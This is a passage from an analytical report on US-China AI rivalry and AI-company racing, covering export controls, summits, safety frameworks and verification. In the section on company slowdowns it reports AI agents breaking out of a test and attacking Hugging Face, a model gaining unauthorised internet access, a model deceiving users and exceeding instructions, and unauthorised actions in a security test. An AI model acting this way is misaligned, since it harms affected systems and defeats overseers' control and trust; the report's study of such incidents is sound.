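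People who write about military AI tend to believe in it, so the 140 articles may exaggerate how worried the PLA was. Two of the writers, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Still, the army's interest has lasted. War on the Rocks counts 967 articles in the PLA's newspaper that mentioned AI or related subjects in 2018 and 2,513 in 2025. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes an ambition to match or exceed the American military by mid-century, a goal too distant to depend on any single American advance.

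### How Americans read China's 2017 plan

China's AI plan of July 2017 set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and called for bringing AI into national defence. The plan, which was public and available to US officials, changed China's stated aims but not its capabilities.

The plan caused alarm in the United States, as would be expected if declared aims drive reactions. In 2018 Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. American commentators claimed that China was winning the race or had already won, and many wanted the United States to copy what they took to be a centrally directed national effort. *The US Factor* describes this picture of China as oversimplified.

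The plan also borrowed a good deal from American documents. In 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI and a research strategy, which many Chinese strategists took as signs that Washington was making AI a national priority. Analysts later found close similarities between these papers and the Chinese plan, in both broad goals and detailed recommendations. Americans then treated the plan as evidence of a Chinese bid for supremacy, although China had copied it from a rival it admired.

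While Americans warned that China was ahead, Chinese authors described their own military AI as "relatively lagging behind". Both claims could be true, because the Americans often meant AI in general. But each side judged the race by its own worst fears, as the perceptions view predicts.

The United States became alarmed about Chinese AI well before it acted. It began to restrict leading Chinese AI companies only in October 2019, and the reason it gave was their part in the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang.

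### When civilian and military buyers look alike

Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, offers a fuller explanation of why American controls tightened. Kot starts from Jervis's idea of distinguishability but applies it to countries as well as technologies. A chip looks the same whether a hospital or an army buys it, so the seller has to judge the buyer. That becomes harder under two conditions:

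- private companies are subordinate to the state, which can press them to divert technology;
- civilian and military industries are closely interwoven, so that an advance in one soon reaches the other.

Kot divides American policy into three periods. Under Mao, the United States saw no meaningful difference between China's civilian and military economies, and it allowed almost no trade with China from the early 1950s until 1971. From the 1970s, market reforms gave Chinese companies more independence, and American controls loosened. Under Xi Jinping, those controls have tightened again as the Communist Party has strengthened its hold on business and pursued "military-civil fusion", a strategy for bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. China's 2017 AI plan made fusion a core mission.

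The 1980s fit the pattern for a different reason. Washington wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, so it sold the PLA torpedoes, radar and equipment for making artillery shells. Because it meant to arm the Chinese military, it did not need to distinguish military users from civilian ones. Distinguishing the two began to matter only after the Tiananmen killings of 1989 ended arms sales and the Soviet collapse removed the common enemy.

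American exporters still wanted Chinese customers, so officials compromised by allowing sales to civilians and refusing them to the military. From 1996, for example, the fastest computer an exporter could sell to a Chinese civilian buyer without a licence was more than three times as fast as the fastest it could sell to a military buyer. The compromise was still in place in 2020, when about $22.6 billion of American exports to China involved controlled dual-use technology and 97.9 percent of that went without a licence.

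The United States restricts sales to particular buyers mainly through the Entity List, which the Commerce Department began in 1997. Companies need permission to send American technology to anyone on it. The number of Chinese entities on the list rose almost sixfold after the first Trump administration added the telecoms company Huawei in May 2019.

| Reason for listing a Chinese entity | May 2019 | March 2025 |
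|---|---|---|
| Military use in China | 132 | 712 |
| Passing technology to Russia | 2 | 132 |
| Passing technology elsewhere | 48 | 139 |
| Human rights abuses | 0 | 76 |

Military use accounts for 66 percent of the additions. By April 2025 China had 1,065 entries, close to Russia's 1,083, although Russia was fighting a war in Ukraine and China was not at war. The United Arab Emirates was third, with 185.

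These figures reflect Washington's suspicions, which were not always well founded. The phone maker Xiaomi sued over its place on a separate Pentagon list of military companies, and the Pentagon removed it. Huawei's listing was based mainly on violations of sanctions against Iran, and Kot notes that the administration also wanted leverage in trade talks.

### From named companies to a whole country

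On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration largely stopped distinguishing between Chinese buyers of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. It required licences for sending these goods to anyone in China, including commercial products not designed for military use. Two export control experts whom Kot quotes concluded that the administration now considered China's ability to make such chips a danger "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use".

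Kot's account helps explain when a state reacts to intentions and when it reacts to capabilities. The United States judged chip sales to Chinese buyers by how the chips would be used until it no longer believed it could tell, and then it restricted the capability itself.

The Commerce Department justified the rule by pointing to capability, saying that the PLA used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Williams (2025) instead describes American policy since 2022 as an effort to counter Xi's ambition. The timing gives Williams some support. The rule came almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Washington distrusted China but China had no AI model that anyone considered a threat to American security. The rule may still have been a response to the capability China was expected to gain, because chips bought in 2022 would have been used to train the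 models of 2024.

Although Taiwan could make far better chips than China could, the United States was much less alarmed by its friend's capability than by its rival's, and it made no attempt to hold Taiwan back. It did start paying companies to build chip factories at home, but largely because it feared that China might attack Taiwan.

Kot acknowledges limits to what one case can prove. The thesis does not examine how Beijing sees American companies, although Chinese strategists have closely studied the links between American industry and the Pentagon and often want to imitate them. A more basic problem is that hostility could cause both the controls and the belief that every Chinese company works for the army. Ruling this out would require comparing two equally hostile periods, one when civilian and military buyers were easy to tell apart and one when they were not, but Kot doubts that such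 a pair exists.

The 1990s come fairly close. Relations worsened over Tiananmen and Taiwan, yet Washington kept loosening its controls on civilian technology, as Kot's theory would predict. But a ban would mostly have shifted sales to European and Japanese companies, because America's allies no longer shared its concerns and the body through which they had co-ordinated controls dissolved in 1994. Kot also suspects that Western confidence in China's eventual liberalisation made Chinese companies look more independent than they were. If so, Washington was responding in the 1990s to what it believed about China, and it may still have been doing so in 2022.

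### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 is closer to a change in capability alone. Anyone could download the model and test it, and the release gave little reason to think that China's aims had changed. Within days Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder also note that Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value on 27 January, as investors worried that efficient models would need fewer of its chips.

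The surprise at R1 is harder to explain than the alarm. According to the Jamestown Foundation, outside assessments had identified DeepSeek as a sophisticated innovator well before R1. In December 2024 the company had published its previous model, V3, with a paper describing how cheaply DeepSeek had trained it. American officials could have anticipated R1 from public information. Many were surprised by a strong model from a little-known company because they expected export controls to keep Chinese laboratories further behind.

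The reaction therefore followed a rise in capability, as the first view predicts, but it came when the news became too prominent to ignore rather than when the evidence first appeared. Beijing's supporters also read too much into the model. Xinhua celebrated R1 as having put China in the lead, while engineers on the Chinese forum Zhihu noted that it still depended on Nvidia's software.

In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing controls. The restriction lasted only about three months. According to press reports that Kot cites, alleged links between DeepSeek's researchers and the PLA may have been one motive, though public evidence of them was limited. Officials might have been responding to how good DeepSeek's model was or to a suspicion that it would serve the PLA.

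### How Washington treated capable friends

A week before R1's release, the outgoing Biden administration had issued a rule that grouped countries by how far it trusted them with advanced chips. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy the chips with few limits. Most other countries faced caps, but could gain better access by showing that they would not let chips reach China. China and other adversaries remained largely barred from buying them.

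The rule set looser limits for Britain and Japan than for poorer countries, even though Britain and Japan could do more with the chips. This strongly favours the intention view, since a rule based only on capability would have limited Britain and Japan more tightly. Yet the middle group included Poland, a NATO ally, and Israel. Neither was hostile, and Washington did not fear Polish AI. It did worry about where the chips might end up, so the limits reflected how reliably a friendly country would guard them as well as how friendly it was.

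The test is limited because these friends were all far behind the United States in AI. Kot mentions one friend that was catching up, Japan, which fought hard with the United States over trade and technology in the 1980s while remaining its military ally. Washington's order of June 2026, which required licences for supplying Anthropic's strongest models even to allies, also suggests that trust has a limit when a capability is dangerous enough.

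The Trump administration withdrew the chip rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. The administration objected that the rule burdened American companies and insulted friendly countries by giving them second-tier status. Those countries' capabilities and intentions had not changed since January, but the party in power in the United States had. According to Fudan University's analysis, Trump's second administration cares more than its predecessors about getting the rest of the world to adopt American AI, and the rule hindered this by rationing American chips.

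### Selling chips to a rival

The administration then applied some of the same reasoning to China. In July 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 there again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

Simple balancing cannot explain this. Chinese models were improving throughout 2025, and few people in Washington believed that Xi's aims had softened, so both the capability view and the intention view predict tighter controls. Three other explanations are more plausible.

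Nvidia wanted the sales and had influence with the president, which is consistent with the domestic interests view. China also had leverage, because it dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that many industries need, and had begun to restrict their export. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, China paused its latest restrictions for a year and the United States paused an expansion of its export control list, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025). The Chinese capability that restrained Washington here was its control of rare earths, which is unrelated to AI.

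The remaining explanation is strategic. Some officials argued that selling older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. By that reasoning, the sales were a form of balancing. But a government that mainly wanted China to depend on American chips would be unlikely to make them more expensive by taking a share of the revenue.

China's response is also hard to explain if it simply wanted more capability. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its H20 chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. They may have worried about how the United States intended to use its control over the supply, and they may also have wanted to protect Huawei's sales.

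### Beijing's reply to calls for a slowdown

In March 2026 Beijing objected to how the United States was using AI and warned of a "Terminator-like" future (Dawn, *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI*, 2026). The Trump administration was seeking unconditional military use of AI companies' models and had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to allow mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. No new model prompted China's warning, so it fits the view that states respond to rivals' intentions, though a government risks very little by issuing a public rebuke.

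In September, American AI executives led by Amodei called for slower development. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied on 14 September that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* shows that the reporter had also asked him about Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security, so "fear-mongering" may have referred to that claim.

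He was more conciliatory the next day. Beijing accepted much of the concern about AI, though not a slowdown designed in America. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he said that China took the risks seriously and wanted to stop AI from getting out of control. He pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, published the day before, and said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

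China's failure to respond when American company executives softened their declared aims does not show that the intention view is wrong, because President Trump had not softened his. On the same day as Guo's first reply, Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and said that the United States had to beat China, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. A Chinese official who cared only about American intentions would have seen no reason to relax after hearing this.

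Each side saw the proposal as serving the other, which is better evidence for the perceptions view. A Global Times editorial said the proposal's real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI. Trump suggested that people spreading fears about AI were helping those who wanted to stop its development, possibly including China.

### The summits of September and November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence", and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

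None of this limited what either country could build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States will not be "putting on brakes" and that the Chinese "want to stop our progress". He put the American lead at a year or more, perhaps two, which is longer than the government's own testers at CAISI had estimated. So if Trump was responding to China's capability, he was responding to a lower estimate of it than CAISI's.

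The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

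Such a promise is not a costly signal, because neither government gives up a weapon by making it and outsiders could not easily tell if either broke it. The agreements make more sense as protection against accidents, which both governments want to avoid whatever they think of each other. They also leave both armies free to deploy new systems, and China-US Focus observes that each side often takes the other's deployments as pressure to catch up.

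### The November rule on remote access

On the day of the Shenzhen talks, a new American chip rule took effect. Earlier controls stopped chips at China's border, but Chinese laboratories had been renting restricted Nvidia chips in other countries. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres, wherever they are, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

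China's progress and American distrust can each explain why Washington would want such a rule, but not easily why it came in November, since Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for years. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* attributes the latest curbs to divisions within the administration. Jensen Huang, who had argued for selling chips to China, had just resigned as head of Nvidia. His departure may have weakened resistance to the rule, though officials must have begun drafting it before he left.

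China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug, breaking nearly five decades of precedent. The Straits Times explains the warmth as an attempt to keep Trump on China's side against the agencies that wanted more controls. If that is right, China treats the United States as several actors with different intentions, and that week it put more effort into influencing American domestic politics than into retaliating.

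### The episodes against the predictions

The table below compares these episodes, along with Beijing's reaction to Mythos, with the three views. The selection favours episodes that drew attention, because an unnoticed jump in capability leaves no reaction to study. This probably makes governments look more responsive to capability than they are.

| Episode | Main reaction | Capability | Intention | Perceptions and domestic interests |
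|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | PLA seminars and a surge of military writing | Predicted | Only if the Third Offset was the cause | Predicted, since the reaction followed a famous match |
| China's AI plan, 2017 | American alarm, with restrictions much later | Not predicted | Predicted | Predicted the exaggeration |
| Military-civil fusion under Xi | A longer Entity List, then country-wide chip controls in 2022 | Fits the 2022 rule better than the list | Predicted | Possible, if hostility shaped how Washington saw Chinese companies |
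| Chip rule favouring allies, January 2025 | Withdrawn in May | Not predicted | Predicted the rule but not its withdrawal | Predicted the withdrawal |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Alarm, then limits on the H20 | Predicted | Not predicted | Predicted the surprise |
| Improving Chinese models, 2025 | Washington approved chip sales | Not predicted | Not predicted | Predicted, though rare earths also mattered |
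| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Alarm in Beijing | Predicted | Also plausible, given Anthropic's record | Explains the worry about political rumours |
| Calls for a slowdown, September 2026 | Beijing rejected them | Predicted | Consistent, since Trump's aims had not changed | Predicted the suspicion on both sides |
| Summits, September and November 2026 | Incident channel and a promise of human control, but no limits on AI | Predicted the lack of limits | Weak support, since the promises cost little | Fits Trump's high estimate of the American lead |
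| Remote access rule, November 2026 | China threatened countermeasures but courted Trump | Predicted the rule but not its timing | Predicted the rule but not its timing | Best explains the timing and Beijing's warmth |

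## What AI companies have responded to

Governments can keep their deliberations secret for decades, but lawsuits and share sales have already forced AI companies to disclose some of theirs. So when we ask what developers were reacting to, we have better evidence of what they said in private than we do for governments.

### Why OpenAI's founders wanted another laboratory

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped to found in 2015, made many of the founders' emails public. In one from May 2015, Sam Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman evidently cared who controlled the technology, since someone who feared only its capabilities would hardly want a second laboratory to build it.

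In February 2016 Musk urged his colleagues at OpenAI to pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". It was making major progress, and he thought it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This may have been unfair to DeepMind's founders, who had reportedly asked Google for an ethics board and a ban on military uses when they sold the company. By 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's other founders, applied the same reasoning to Musk. They told him they shared his fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that this was why they objected to giving Musk the control he wanted over OpenAI.

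The founders started a rival laboratory out of distrust, and DeepMind's lead influenced how much money they thought it needed. In December 2018 Musk, who had left the board, said OpenAI had no chance of staying relevant beside Google unless it raised billions of dollars a year. Personal ambition may have mattered too. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reproduces a diary entry that Musk had publicised, in which Brockman wondered what would take him to $1 billion. Brockman replied that Musk had cherry-picked it. Both sides of the lawsuit chose documents that helped their case, so it is hard to tell from the record which motive was strongest.

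In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The promise depends on both the rival's capability and its intentions. OpenAI is left to judge both, and a company that is losing a race has an obvious reason to decide that its rival's values fall short.

### Google's reaction to ChatGPT

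When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from general release, partly because mistakes could damage the company's reputation. Within weeks the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and in April it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. It also reportedly created a fast track for ethics reviews of AI products.

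OpenAI's technology can't have surprised Google much, since Google's own researchers had invented the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT is built. But millions of people were now using a competitor's product. Google's parent company also lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day after an advertisement showed Bard getting a fact wrong. Google was therefore reacting mostly to what OpenAI had done with its capability and to the publicity, and didn't need to form a view of OpenAI's long-term aims.

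Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. Even so, according to the *New York Times*, OpenAI's executives released ChatGPT when they did partly because they worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. A company that holds a product back can release it at any time, so its restraint gives competitors little security.

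### When companies may lower their safeguards

Some developers' safety policies set out in advance how they might respond to a less careful rival. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

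OpenAI was still using this framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* applied the framework's threshold for Critical cyber capability to the new model. But OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the clause may be changed or dropped.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 contained a looser condition, saying that Google's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google has since revised the document.

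Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a clause much like OpenAI's. It let the company lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to argue publicly for regulation. That month the company went further and dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *TIME* also reported that the new policy includes a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders think both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

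| Policy | When the company may do less | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The rival's capability and conduct |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Rivals' policies and conduct, whatever their models can do |
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | A rival passes a dangerous threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | The rival's present or expected capability, and its conduct |
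| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic is not in the lead, or does not consider the risk significant | Relative capability, and Anthropic's own view of the danger |

None of these conditions depends on what a rival ultimately wants. A developer with poor safeguards would trigger OpenAI's clause even if its motives were excellent, and good safeguards would keep a developer with sinister motives from triggering it.

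The usual argument for such clauses is that once one dangerous system is available, a second adds little danger. The argument is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, because a terrorist who can already get instructions from one model gains little from another. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. If each of two systems has an independent 5 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 10 percent.

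A company can also avoid using its clause by rewriting the policy, as Anthropic did in February. It had done something similar before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including early warning tests, before training any model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having published those tests. Anthropic said a 2024 revision had replaced the original promise.

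February's change also seems inconsistent with the reason given for it. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview that month, and Amodei later said that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding the model back until June. Executives may not yet have known how far ahead they were, or they may have been thinking of later models. Either way, they were responding to expectations of their rivals that soon proved too high.

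### Whether competition has shortened testing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess its newest models for serious risks. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers were given six months for that model. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly. A year earlier OpenAI had reportedly squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week. It unveiled that model on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference.

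The launch date suggests a response to competition, because a company that wants to upstage a rival's event has to plan around the rival's schedule. But OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Companies also release models more often than they did in 2023, and a small update may need less testing than a new generation. Customers and investors would want fast releases even from a company with no close competitor. Separating these possible causes of shorter testing would require data on how long comparable tests took when rivals were close and when they were far behind, which companies have not published.

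The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In late July, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed the most severe risks, and spread the work among other teams, according to a Russian report, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, only about a month after GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI also made its reviews stricter, at a cost it would not have accepted if it cared only about keeping up. Its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

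### What executives said about slowing down

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would prefer slower progress. Transformer describes them as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do better by racing whatever the other did. Hassabis's willingness to stop if everyone else did is closer to Jervis's stag hunt, in which players fail to cooperate because they doubt that the others will. Amodei mainly doubted foreign rivals, saying that Anthropic couldn't slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to a transcript of the podcast The AI Daily Brief.

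On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's reply put the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (CNA, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*). Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

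Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the entire internet.

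He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments. Anthropic committed only to the first.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supports evaluators but says a handful of companies must not control the technology. None of these replies committed a company to a slower pace. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down,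 Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Doing so would lengthen the deployment lag and leave rivals less sure of each other's capabilities.

OpenAI's promise on evaluators is nevertheless the clearest case of one company matching another's declared policy. Amodei explains such matching as a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, objects that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence, which gives others a reason to do the same. Both effects could easily occur together, since a rival can copy Anthropic's safety practices to keep its staff and also match its speed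 to keep its customers.

### Whether anyone slowed down because a rival did

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026. In the table, pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a large amount of data. Reinforcement learning is a later stage that rewards the model for good results.

| When | What the company did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a British security test |
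| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, and put its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face attack, and early signs of Astra's cyber skills |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models | A model in training had gained limited access to the internet |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model deceived users more than its predecessor did and exceeded its instructions |
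| November to January | Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | To improve alignment and protect the model from theft |

No public document shows that either company slowed down because the other had. OpenAI's August pause came before Amodei's essay. Its September halt followed a flaw in its network settings, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor test results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes both decisions as ways to meet the company's own safety standards.

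The companies seem to have learned from each other's accidents. After OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems, and Nolan (2026) dates its training pause to the weeks after that disclosure. Amodei wrote that every leading developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. These are reactions to a rival's accident rather than to the rival's capabilities or intentions. Companies that build similar systems by similar methods can treat a competitor's accident as evidence about their own models.

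Anthropic's postponement is the most likely case of one company matching another's restraint. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter, argued in late September that Anthropic was now in a position to reciprocate because Opus 5.5, released on 22 September while OpenAI's training was halted, had given it a clear lead. The post suggested that Anthropic release no stronger model until the end of the year unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

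But Anthropic did delay the model after those. On 26 October, about four weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had "recently" put off pretraining for more than a month, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The timing would fit reciprocity, but it would fit Armstrong and colleagues' model equally well, since a leader whose rival stumbles can take more care without losing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was already winning when Amodei called for a slower race. But a lead cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also had one when it loosened its policy in February, before the summer's accidents.

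Sources also disagree about how much the delay sets Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be nearly half its lead, provided that a late start means an equally late release. Tech Trenches replies that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin, and that the products Anthropic sells arrived on schedule. It concedes that a false statement to investors carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move something. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company reassigned more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to work such as alignment, which would be hard to fake for long because the staff would know.

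Google has shown no public sign of slowing. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. But a model released in October was probably well into development before Amodei's September essay, so the release dates are weak evidence of what Google decided afterwards. The best evidence would be training schedules from before and after each announcement. Google, Meta and Musk's company have not published theirs, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released only fragments.

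The statements were also a weak test of whether companies respond to intentions. An executive who would stop if everyone else did has given competitors no reason to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh's models show how firms that all take this position can keep racing. Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, whatever its rivals do. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. If both positions are sincere, Anthropic would accept a delay four to six times as long, provided its American rivals had to accept it too.

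### How companies differ from states

Governments can force a company to stop, which nobody can do to a great power. Washington's licensing order in June, for example, shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AI #173* reports that officials acted because they had learned from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, that users could get around Fable's safeguards. A company that distrusts a rival can therefore ask for regulation instead of racing, though it may also ask for rules that favor itself. The law can also hinder restraint, because competition authorities are suspicious of rivals that agree to hold back their products. Amodei wants the government to permit some kinds of coordination, while Altman thinks companies can start on common safety standards without waiting for an exemption. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

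Companies can also merge. DeepMind's founders sold their laboratory to a stronger company, which few states would do voluntarily. In November 2023, after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger, and Amodei declined. A merger ends a rivalry without requiring either side to trust the other's promises, but it concentrates the technology, as OpenAI's founders had feared Google would. Regulators may object. In January the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating deals in which large companies hire a start-up's staff without formally buying it.

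AI staff move between rival companies, which generals and weapons designers seldom do between rival states. John Schulman helped to found OpenAI, moved to Anthropic and is now chief scientist of another competitor, Thinking Machines. People who move take technical knowledge with them, which narrows the gaps between laboratories. They also know what their former colleagues are like, so AI executives probably have better evidence of one another's intentions than presidents do. That evidence is not always reassuring. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety. Employees can also warn the public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's September essay and said that AI firms were putting competition ahead of safety.

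Rival companies also share customers and owners. A business can switch models or pay for both, so a developer that pauses may lose revenue within weeks, long before a state that paused would feel any military effect. Among owners, Google holds part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, and in January Sequoia, an investor in OpenAI, was reportedly planning to invest in Anthropic. An owner with a stake in both competitors loses less when one slows down and the other gains, which should make restraint easier to accept, but it may also have less reason to object when both race.

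## Whether limits on AI can be verified

Verification means checking, in a way a distrustful party can accept, that a rival is keeping to a limit or has declared its activity truthfully. Governments have seldom managed this with weapons. A company that obeyed the waiting period Amodei wants Congress to impose would want proof that its rivals were obeying it too. The United States and China would want stronger proof, because no court can settle their disputes.

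### Why proof of compliance can cost too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states rarely limit their arms because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain the rarity, because a state that feared cheating could ask to send inspectors. But a visit that shows a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. A deal therefore requires inspections that reveal enough to ensure cheating is not worthwhile, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or outbuild the other.

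Sometimes the two requirements cannot both be met. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a declining country, that two countries dispute a prize worth 1 a year, and that holding it forever is worth 10. One country, the builder, could secretly try to develop a new weapon. Each yearly attempt costs 0.1 and has a 20 percent chance of success, after which the builder could demand 7 of the 10. The other country, the inspector, would rather fight now than wait for the builder to succeed. A war would leave the inspector with 6 and the builder with 2, and destroy the other 2.

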